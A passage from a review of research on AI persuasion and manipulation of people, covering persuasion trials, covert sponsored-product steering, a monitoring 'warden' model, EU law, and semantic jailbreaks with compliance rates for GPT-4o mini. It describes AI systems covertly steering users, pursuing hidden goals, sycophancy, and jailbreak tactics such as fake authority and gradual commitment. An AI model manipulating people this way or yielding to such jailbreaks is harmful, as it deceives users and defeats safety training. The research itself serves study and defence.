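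Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, carried out all three stages. They trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, on records of people playing simple games. Training minimised the sum of −log π(a), where π(a) is the probability the network gave to a, the choice the person made. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, to find inputs that led the first network to produce the target behaviour.

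In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face when they won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so someone who saw every reward would have had no reason to prefer either. Yet the 157 people who played against it chose its target square 70% of the time.

The adversary did this by timing the rewards. It assigned the target's rewards to turns when the player was likely to choose the target, and used up the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square. Suppose a player chooses the target 70 times and finds 20 of its rewards, but chooses the other square 30 times and finds only 3. The player then sees a reward on 29% of target choices and 10% of the others. Preferring the target is reasonable given that evidence, so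 the adversary succeeded by selecting what the player saw and didn't need the player to reason badly.

These tactics depended on the kind of learner. An adversary trained on human choices got Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, to pick the target only 55% of the time, while one trained on Q-learning itself got it to do so 73% of the time.

In the second game, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols and had no information about how a particular player was doing. It placed more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people made more mistakes with them. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

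The third was a trust game. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could pass some to a partner. The experimenter tripled the amount passed, and the partner chose how much to return. When the partner was an adversary trained to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Another adversary, trained with the same technique to equalise the two players' earnings, left a smaller gap than random repayments did.

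Dezfouli and colleagues gave their adversaries unusual power, because players saw only what the adversary chose and had only cents at stake. Their model of human choice learned from ordinary play, so its predictions may be poor in the unusual situations that the search for an adversary creates. In the game with two squares, the adversary steered the model to the target 76% of the time and real people 70% of the time, although differences between the groups of participants may explain part of the gap.

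### Images that fool networks and nudge people

A similar search can find adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that make a neural network mislabel it. The attacker looks for the change that most raises the probability the network assigns to a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel within ε of its original value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 2 allows only a very slight change.

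*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether image changes designed to fool neural networks also affect people. In one experiment, participants viewed two altered copies of the same picture for as long as they liked. Both might show an omelette, with one altered to push networks towards the label "cat" and the other towards a different wrong label. Participants had to say which looked more like a cat. In other rounds, they had to say which looked more like the other category, to check that they weren't just choosing the more distorted copy.

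With ε = 2, people's answers matched the alteration 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network's answers matched it 85.3% of the time, even though the researchers had designed the alterations using other networks. The effect on people grew as ε increased.

People showed this bias only when they had little other information. Participants made few mistakes, even with ε = 16, when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them what a single altered picture showed. The researchers conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. They leave open whether an attacker could use these patterns to change a more consequential impression, such as how trustworthy a politician looks.

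Agreement between people and networks can also depend on how researchers pose the question. Dujmović and colleagues examined this in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, using a different set of images from earlier research. A network had labelled one image, an orange curve, as a volcano. Participants chose between volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp, all of which can contain a similar shape. When the researchers controlled for details like this, people's agreement with the network fell to near chance.

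### Centaur, a general model of human choices

Dezfouli and colleagues needed a separate model for each game, but a more recent model, Centaur, covers many kinds of experiment. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They made it by fine-tuning the language model Llama 3.1 70B on written records of 160 psychology experiments, which contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people.

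The researchers tested Centaur on participants whose choices were not in its training data. They scored each model by the average of −log(probability given to the person's actual choice), so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 64% for the actual choice. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58 (about 56%), and models that psychologists had built for particular tasks scored 0.56 (about 57%). Centaur beat these specialised models in all but one experiment.

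Centaur also made better predictions than unmodified Llama when the researchers changed the story around a familiar task, added a third option, or gave it logic problems, which were absent from its training data. In a study where people had to predict what other players would do, it was right about human players 64% of the time but about artificial players only 35%, much like the people in the original study.

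These tests measure prediction, and predicting behavior well under ordinary conditions doesn't guarantee the ability to control it under unusual ones. The data mostly cover learning and decision-making, and Binz and colleagues list social psychology among the areas they want to add. They also say the data lean towards Western, educated populations and lack much of the personal information needed to capture individual differences. A model trained on these data would be poor at predicting which argument would persuade a particular person.

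Centaur could still help someone search for ways to influence people. Binz and colleagues suggest using it to find experimental designs that produce the largest effects before running them on people. An adversary would use it in much the same way for a different purpose, and would also need to check the results on real people.

### The large persuasion trials of 2025

Political persuasion is a more realistic test, because people can argue back and often have views of their own. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

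On average, the conditions moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side, while a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them 11.8 points. Conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36 to 42% of the original effect.

The experiments also compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
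|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion reward model, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion reward model, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 |

The persuasion reward model is the closest counterpart to Dezfouli's method. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 possible replies and used the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. People with modest resources could therefore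 build a strong persuader without relying on a commercial model and its safeguards.

No method of personalisation added more than a point to the models' persuasive effect, much less than many people had feared. The researchers gave models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions also trained them on details such as age, gender and party. Filling conversations with checkable claims increased persuasion more, and the number of such claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions.

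Many of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to persuade with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of the model's claims would be inaccurate.

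False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. A model pushed to produce many supporting facts may include false ones because it has run out of true ones.

### Newer models against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the issues themselves and had paid time to prepare. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with a neutral chat, and how much further AI moved them.

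| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of more claims from that of longer or faster replies. But the results suggest that AI won by supplying more material, and they give no sign that it had found a hidden weakness in its readers.

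Whether this counts as manipulation is debatable. Learning new facts is a good reason to change one's mind, but the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. They seem to have responded partly to how many claims supported a position, and an advocate can produce many claims for a weak case too.

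Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months and found that AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The same models could also change what people did. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

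Changing behaviour may require different methods from changing opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people in the United Kingdom to consider signing real petitions. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Providing information about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures, although it still raised the share who signed by 16.2 points.

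The effects on opinions and signatures were uncorrelated across conditions, but with only 15 conditions in one experiment and 8 in the other, a moderate correlation could have gone unnoticed. A further analysis found that opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who did, which may explain the lack of correlation. A trial that measures only opinions would miss AI's ability to get supporters to act.

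### Covert influence in shopping and everyday chats

Participants in these trials knew what they were discussing and usually had a view about it. People may be easier to steer when they have no firm preference and don't know that the model is promoting something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

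| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books highly | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Only 22% of people noticed any bias in the openly persuasive chatbot, and 15% noticed it in the covert one. The sponsored books were chosen at random and were no better on average than the others, so quality doesn't explain the shift in people's choices. This makes the shift stronger evidence of susceptibility than a change in political opinion would be.

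The harm to each participant may have been small. People could exchange their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people in the persuasion conditions who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points. One enjoyable book can easily replace another, and someone choosing a mortgage might be harder to redirect.

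Political influence in ordinary use was far weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with the features of a commercial product and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each voter's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

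Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In an imagined referendum, these would be vote shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert effect is close to the limit of what the study could detect, and its 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 0.069.

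The covert effect can be split into two parts:

average effect = share of people reached × effect on those reached.

Being in the covert group raised the share of people who encountered a persuasive remark by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those reached. An open conversation had an effect of 0.36, so if the remarks had been as powerful, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18. Limited reach therefore cut the effect roughly in half, and the weakness of the remarks cut it by a further factor of about five.

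Velez and colleagues found other signs that more exposure would not have made the chatbot much more persuasive. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for persuasion saw over twice as many persuasive remarks but were no more persuaded. Arguing more forcefully would have risked discovery. Even with the restrained version, users were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to recommend it.

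A determined company might influence people more than the study's chatbot did, because the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more cautious. On the other hand, the researchers chose an issue on which few people hold firm views, and they added news stories and suggested topics to give the chatbot more opportunities to influence participants.

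### Are minds already broadly exploitable?

In 2023, some contributors to AI safety forums argued that behavioural data had already made people's minds broadly exploitable. Social media companies record how huge numbers of people react to posts, and their algorithms can test many combinations of posts to see what changes behaviour. The contributors argued that this testing could uncover weaknesses psychologists have never described, much as hackers find flaws that a software's maker doesn't know about. One proposed example involves social status. If people mostly hear an idea from someone they find ridiculous, they may avoid thinking about it.

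Someone replying in the same discussions took the danger seriously but doubted that new tricks were the main concern. Software companies repair flaws once they know about them, so hackers need new ones. Human weaknesses last, so cult leaders, demagogues and pyramid schemes still succeed with old methods. They need a supply of people on whom those methods work, and AI could help them find such people and talk to them cheaply.

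The measured effects give the stronger claim little support. Using a model of human responses to search for persuasive replies added 2.3 points for open models and 0.6 for commercial ones. The largest advantage over human experts seems to have come from supplying more claims, a familiar way to persuade people. When a machine steered people strongly, as in the games and the bookshop, it controlled most of what they saw and they had little reason to resist.

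These experiments cannot rule out the claim, because large platforms have far more data than academic researchers and can run experiments that nobody else sees. Some supporters of the claim therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks people are safe from such influence. That may be a sensible rule for choosing precautions, but a lack of public evidence does not show how large a secret effect would be.

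The reply about vulnerable people is harder to test because an average across everyone can hide a large effect on a small group. Williams and colleagues' model, for example, learned to exploit 2% of simulated users.

The weak results for personalisation do not show how well targeting would work, because none of the persuasion trials selected people whom a model predicted would be unusually easy to influence. In those trials, a model adapted its arguments to whoever had signed up, whereas a manipulator could choose whom to approach and when. The participants were also mostly paid volunteers, who may differ from people in a crisis or those who depend heavily on a chatbot.

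## Protecting human judgement from manipulation

Cognitive security means protecting people's beliefs and decisions from harmful influence. Its name and many of its proposed defences come from computer security, but researchers have tested very few of the defences on people.

### Two definitions

The definition above depends on whether an influence is dangerous. It follows *Position: AI Development Should Prioritize Cognitive Security*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICLR. In *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area*, Jacob Steinhardt (2026) instead defines the term as "the ability of humans to maintain control over their beliefs and actions".

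Both definitions cover an ordinary scam, but some other cases meet only one of them. If a fitness app secretly exploits its users' fear of letting a friend down, and they exercise more and become healthier, they have lost some control but the influence isn't hazardous. If a chatbot makes an open, sincere and mistaken case for an extreme diet, and a reader thinks it over and follows it, the influence is hazardous even though nobody bypassed the reader's reasoning.

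One reader of Steinhardt's essay objected that people never control their beliefs. They have some influence over what they believe, but so do mentors, friends, advertisers and propagandists. If cognitive security required full control, nobody would ever have had it.

The objection rules out full control, but people can still have different degrees of control. They have more when they can notice an influence, check the claims behind it and change their minds if the reasons turn out to be bad. By that standard, the chatbot that secretly promoted sponsored books reduced its users' control, because most never noticed the bias and so had no reason to allow for it. A friend who openly disagrees with someone does not reduce their control, even if the friend wins the argument.

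The same reader suggested that people should know about and agree to any attempt to change their beliefs. This would rule out the covert bookseller, but consent doesn't make the content accurate. In the persuasion trials, people who had agreed to discuss politics still could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false.

### Where the comparison with computer security fails

Comparing manipulation to hacking is useful in some ways. Fraudsters reuse techniques that work, as hackers do, so potential victims benefit when others share what they have seen. Developers can also test a model for manipulation before release, much as they test software for security flaws.

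Some writers take the comparison further and describe the mind as a layered computer. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security*, the security expert Bruce Schneier recommends a scheme by K. Melton in which most attacks affect a layer called the NeuroCompiler. This layer interprets sensory information before a person is aware of it. Melton uses the term for what Kahneman called System 1, or fast, automatic thinking. The scheme suggests defences that slow people down, such as a delay before a payment. These would be less effective against the most successful method in the persuasion trials, which was to give people many factual claims to consider at length.

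In an opinion piece for the Belgian newspaper *De Standaard*, Vincent Ginis and Sam Klein propose a shared registry of manipulation techniques, modelled on the public databases where security researchers record software flaws. An entry on false authority, for example, could explain how the trick works, describe known cases and list any tested defences.

A registry entry for a software flaw can name the affected product, so users know whether they are at risk. There is no equivalent list of the people affected by a manipulation technique, and its effects depend heavily on the setting, as the persuasion trials showed. A useful registry would therefore need to record whom each technique works on, how well, and under what conditions, and researchers have made few of those measurements.

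Publication is also harder to time. Security researchers often keep a flaw secret until the software's maker has released a patch. Nobody can patch a human weakness such as trust in authority, so a registry would have to publish weaknesses that people still have. Publishing old tricks would do little harm, since fraudsters already know them. If researchers discovered a powerful new technique, publishing it could help attackers more than anyone else.

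Manipulation is also harder to detect than most attacks on software. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call in which AI had generated all the other participants. Such a theft becomes obvious once someone looks for the money. But Ginis and Klein point out that when a belief changes, people usually construct a justification afterwards, if they notice the change at all.

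Manipulation, like a computer intrusion, can stay hidden for a long time. An investigator can compare an infected machine with a clean copy, but a person has no such record of their earlier opinions unless they wrote them down. Ginis and Klein advise people to track how their beliefs change, which would provide part of that record but could not show whether a change was for the better.

That last problem arises because human thinking, unlike software, has no intended function against which to define a malfunction. Human attention also lacks the owners who pay to protect software, and companies that profit from exploiting attention have little reason to fund its defence.

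### A short lesson in checking

The simplest defence is to teach people to be careful. *Think First, Verify Always* (Aydin, 2025) tested a three-minute lesson on 151 US adults. The lesson taught them to think about a problem themselves before asking an AI, and to check important information with an independent source before acting on it. A control group spent the same time learning about software updates, backups and passwords.

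Both groups then took the same 18-question test on situations such as receiving a possible AI-written phishing message or making an urgent decision based on AI output.

| What the questions covered | Score after the lesson | Control group's score |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising AI-driven threats | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Verifying information | 54.4% | 43.4% |
| Deciding under pressure or doubt | 84.7% | 76.0% |
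| Acting ethically | 52.0% | 36.0% |
| Recording and explaining decisions | 84.2% | 81.3% |
| Overall | 65.3% | 57.4% |

The overall gain of 7.9 percentage points, or about 1.4 more correct answers, is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017). Of the five areas, only verification and ethics showed a statistically significant difference on their own, so the trial gives little evidence that people became better at recognising a threat.

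The test also measured how well people applied the same five principles that Aydin's lesson had taught. On some ethical questions, an answer counted as correct if it matched values that Aydin had chosen in advance, such as fairness and consent. People may have learned which answers the test favoured without becoming harder to manipulate. They took the test immediately after the lesson, and nobody tried to manipulate them during the study, so the benefit might fade over time or fail against a skilled persuader.

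To follow advice to verify claims, people also need a way to check them. *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (Aydin, 2025) tested similar instructions on seven language models that had no outside sources to consult. When a prompt contained a false technical claim, the instruction to verify made six of the seven models repeat the claim more often, by 15% to 135%. This result may not apply to people, but it is a reason not to assume that sensible reminders are harmless.

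### An AI that watches the conversation

A second AI can watch for manipulation, rather than leaving people to spot it themselves. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues call this model a warden in *LLM Wardens* (2026). It reads the conversation between a person and an AI, and after each turn it either sends the person a private warning or stays silent. It cannot see the other model's private reasoning, and it cannot block messages, so the person still decides.

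The researchers tested the idea in a preregistered study with 120 people, who each made four decisions with the help of an AI. In two of the decisions, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal that conflicted with the participant's interests. In the other two, it gave honest help. Half of the design included a warden. The manipulator was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model.

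Without a warden, participants made the choice that the manipulator wanted 65.4% of the time. With one, they did so 30.4% of the time.

| Decision | The manipulator's goal | Drop in its success with a warden | How the warden affected honest help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Get the weaker candidate chosen | 19 points | It mistook discussion of the candidates' trade-offs for steering |
| File access | Get access to the user's whole home folder | 39 points | Users offered narrower access, such as a single file |
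| Business strategy | Get a bold plan chosen over a safer one | 38 points | More users made the best choice |
| Investment | Sell a worse fund with a high fee | 45 points | Some users worried too much about the worst case |

The drop in the hiring task was not statistically significant. The 65.4% may also include participants who would have made the manipulator's choice without any persuasion. This doesn't affect the comparison between people with and without a warden, because the researchers assigned them at random.

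The main cost is false alarms. When the AI was honest, the warden reduced the share of people who made the appropriate choice by 8.6 points. That is much smaller than the 35-point benefit against a manipulator, but most everyday conversations are probably honest. Let q be the share of conversations that are manipulative, and suppose that a manipulated decision does as much harm as wrongly rejecting good advice. The warden breaks even when

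35.0 × q = 8.6 × (1 − q),

which gives q = 0.20. If fewer than one in five conversations are manipulative, the warden spoils more good decisions than it saves. If only one in a hundred are, a manipulated decision would have to do about 24 times as much harm as a rejected piece of good advice to make the warden worthwhile. A warden therefore makes most sense where manipulation is common or mistakes are expensive, for example when a customer is dealing with a seller's AI or moving a large sum of money.

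This estimate may be too harsh, because some of the 8.6 points came from people who offered narrower file access, which is often a sensible compromise. Better wardens could also raise fewer false alarms. The study used an ordinary model with a prompt, but Wachowiak and colleagues plan to fine-tune models for the job.

They also ran 16,212 simulated conversations, across 14 kinds of decision, in which a language model took the user's place. Manipulators succeeded in 34.7% of cases when there was no warden. A warden no more capable than the simulated user cut this to 13.5%, and one as capable as the manipulator cut it to 10.8%. A defender may therefore not need to be as capable as the attacker. But the manipulators were off-the-shelf models that had not been trained to get past a warden. A manipulator trained against a warden might learn tactics that the warden misses, as Williams and colleagues'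 model did with a filter.

A warden is also a new source of influence. Participants rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5 on average, so a biased or compromised warden could mislead them effectively. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that it might treat some values or groups as more suspect than others, and that it needs access to private conversations. Running it on the user's device would help with privacy. In the simulations, the content of the warnings seemed to matter, but the researchers have not tested whether people respond to that content or just become more careful when any warning appears.

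### Testing models on simulated people

Recruiting people to test every new model is slow and expensive, and some experiments would be unethical, such as trying to induce delusions in volunteers to find out whether a chatbot can cause them. Some safety researchers therefore want to test models on simulated people and use smaller studies of real people to check the simulations.

Critics in AI safety forums warn that a simulator that accurately predicts how a chatbot affects people could also help someone design a chatbot that affects them more. An evaluator would use the simulated people to measure how much harm a model does. A manipulator could run the same test on thousands of versions and keep the most harmful one, as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary did with a model of human choice. The critics want a test that is realistic enough to reveal danger but not realistic enough to train a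 harmful chatbot, and nobody has shown how to build such a test.

Defenders of the idea reply that a simulated user only has to be realistic enough to draw out the behaviour a model would show to a real user. It doesn't have to predict how that behaviour would change someone over several months, because researchers can study those changes in real people. They add that an unscrupulous company with millions of users gains little from a simulator, because it can already experiment on those users. A simulator is more useful to independent evaluators, who have no such users, and it also lets them put every model through the same test.

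This reply is convincing for large companies but doesn't cover everyone who might want to manipulate people. A gang of fraudsters or a small political campaign has no large user base, and might gain as much from a simulator as an evaluator would. Testing on a simulator also avoids the complaints and leaks that experiments on real users can prompt. Evaluators could reduce the risk by keeping their best simulators private and publishing only the results, but outsiders would then find it harder to check them.

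Current simulations may be too crude to help either side much. When Wachowiak and colleagues repeated their four scenarios with simulated users instead of people, no single language model predicted people's decisions well, because each one made nearly the same choice every time. Averaging over several models came closer to people's decisions, but many differences remained.

One way to study long-term effects is to take the technology away instead of exposing people to more of it. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues did this with social media, paying a random group of Facebook users to stop using the site and comparing them with those who carried on. A similar study of chatbots would not expose anyone to additional harm, but it may become harder to run as AI spreads into other products and fewer people can avoid it.

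### The European ban on harmful manipulation

The European Union's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation outright. Harmful manipulation and deception come first among nine prohibited practices on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, and this ban has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

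- Someone sells, supplies or uses the AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or aim to, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The result is significant harm, or is reasonably likely to be.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed decision and the harm. The table applies these conditions to three products modelled on experiments discussed earlier. No court has ruled on these examples.

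| Product | Manipulative or deceptive? | Significant harm? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shopping chatbot that secretly promotes sponsored books | Yes | No, the loss is small and easily reversed | Outside this ban, though consumer law may apply |
| A chatbot that has learned to encourage some users to take drugs | Yes, even if nobody intended it | Yes | Banned, unless the provider had taken adequate precautions |
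| A chatbot that argues openly for a policy with accurate facts | No | Not relevant | Lawful persuasion |

The European Commission explains in its guidelines that a system can fall under the ban whether or not its provider intends manipulation, for example because "reinforcement learning from human feedback can be 'gamed' through manipulative techniques". A provider has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the provider had taken appropriate steps to prevent harm. This gives developers a legal reason to look for manipulative behaviour before release.

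Regulators normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. The Commission lets them consider effects on particular individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised or affects a vulnerable group. That exception matters for a model like the one Williams and colleagues studied, which learned to exploit only a small minority of its simulated users.

In practice the ban is narrow. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the threshold as high and partly subjective. "Significant harm" has no fixed definition, and a gradual change in someone's political views might never qualify. Under the guidelines, the ban should be read narrowly because breaches carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines are non-binding, as the Commission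 noted in *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

National authorities enforce the ban, and anyone can complain to them. The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The first test of the rules concerns incidents at AI laboratories rather than manipulation (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

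Other European laws cover some of what the ban leaves out. The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, and data protection law requires companies to handle personal data fairly. The EU may also blacklist ten manipulative designs, according to a leaked draft described in Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). Such a list could be easier to enforce than the AI Act's ban if regulators did not have to prove significant harm in each case, but companies could look for designs not on it.

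### Developers' own policies

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. These frameworks differ on manipulation. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks, and said it would instead deal with the problem through usage rules, such as limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, but none for persuasion.

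The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, pushes these policies closer together. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to assess the risks of harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

Neither rules about misuse nor thresholds for exceptional persuasive power would have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because nobody was misusing the model and it had no unusual ability to persuade. Tests of ordinary behaviour, such as the sycophancy tests OpenAI promised afterwards, are more likely to catch a model that has learned to please its users at their expense, provided the tests also cover the small groups most likely to be harmed.

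## Jailbreaks that work through meaning, and whether models inherit human weaknesses

Fraudsters get people to break rules by claiming authority, inventing emergencies or asking for a little more each time, and the same tactics can get a language model to break its rules. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. A semantic jailbreak does this through the meaning of fluent text. A reader can usually see how it is meant to work, which is not true of many jailbreaks that algorithms find by trial and error.

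Because these methods resemble the ones that work on people, some researchers think models picked up the weakness from human writing. If so, each fix has to work against patterns the model learned from trillions of words. Others think safety training left out requests worded in these ways, in which case developers can fix much of the problem by adding examples of them.

### The main families

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, sort jailbreaks into seven families, drawing on 1,364 conversations in which students attacked an Italian model. *TRACE* (2026), which aims to detect manipulation over several turns, lists 11 cues. Four kinds of appeal are especially common:

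- Claimed authority: the user cites an expert or institution, or claims an administrator's right to lift the usual restrictions.
- Role-play: the user asks the model to play a character or puts the request inside a story, so that refusing would mean stepping out of the role.
- Gradual commitment: the user begins with something harmless and moves towards the harmful request in small steps. Psychologists call the human version the foot-in-the-door technique.
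- Emotional appeal: the user expresses urgency, distress or affection, so that a refusal seems unkind.

Attackers often combine jailbreaks that work through meaning. These jailbreaks are hard to filter out because honest users say the same things. A nurse may mention her job when asking about a dangerous dose, and a novelist may ask for help writing a convincing villain.

### The inheritance argument

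The argument that models inherit human weaknesses has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Human writing records how people yield to influence.
2. Language models learn to predict that writing.
3. Models therefore yield to the same influences.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, applied this reasoning to seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who is one of the co-authors. In the case of authority, they suggest that titles and credentials often come before words of acceptance in the training text. A model trained on that text would learn that

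P(agreement | request and expert's name) > P(agreement | request).

It could reproduce this pattern without feeling any respect for experts. The researchers later suggested that raters may reinforce it by rewarding polite and cooperative replies.

Training on human writing doesn't by itself mean that a model inherits human weaknesses. Human writing also includes warnings about fraud and stories about people who see through a con, so a model could learn to respond to flattery with suspicion. Post-training then changes which of these patterns the model follows. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tried to separate the effects of pre-training, fine-tuning data and chance on models' cognitive biases, and concluded that the biases originate in pre-training and that fine-tuning modifies them. This supports pre-training as a source of human-like errors, but a bias in reasoning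 is different from a willingness to grant a forbidden request.

The rival explanation is mismatched generalisation, which Wei and colleagues described in 2023. Safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the model can interpret, so a model that refuses a plain request may comply with the same request in a cipher or with odd spelling. People don't become more willing to reveal a secret when asked in cipher, so gaps in safety training must explain some jailbreaks. It is still unclear whether they also explain the semantic ones.

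If these jailbreaks work because models inherit human weaknesses, cues that sway people should sway models in the same direction, and other cues should have little effect. If they work because safety training has gaps, unfamiliar wording should weaken refusals whether or not it would sway a person. Both explanations could be true if models learn a tendency to agree from human text and safety training fails to counter it in unfamiliar cases.

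### 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini

Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. For each of the seven principles, they wrote a persuasive message and a control of similar length, tone and context. In the authority pair, for example, the persuasive message said a famous AI developer had vouched for the request, while the control named someone who knew nothing about AI. They ran each version 1,000 times, and another language model judged whether GPT-4o mini had complied.

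Compliance rose from 33.3% with the controls to 72.0% with the persuasive messages. The table gives the results by principle, along with those of a larger study on newer models. Each cell shows the control rate, then the rate for the persuasive message.

| Principle | What the persuasive message added | GPT-4o mini, insult | GPT-4o mini, drug | Three newer models, drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An expert behind the request | 32% to 72% | 5% to 95% | 25% to 35% |
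| Commitment | A milder request already granted | 19% to 100% | 1% to 100% | 47% to 83% |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 28% to 50% | 100% to 100% | 19% to 26% |
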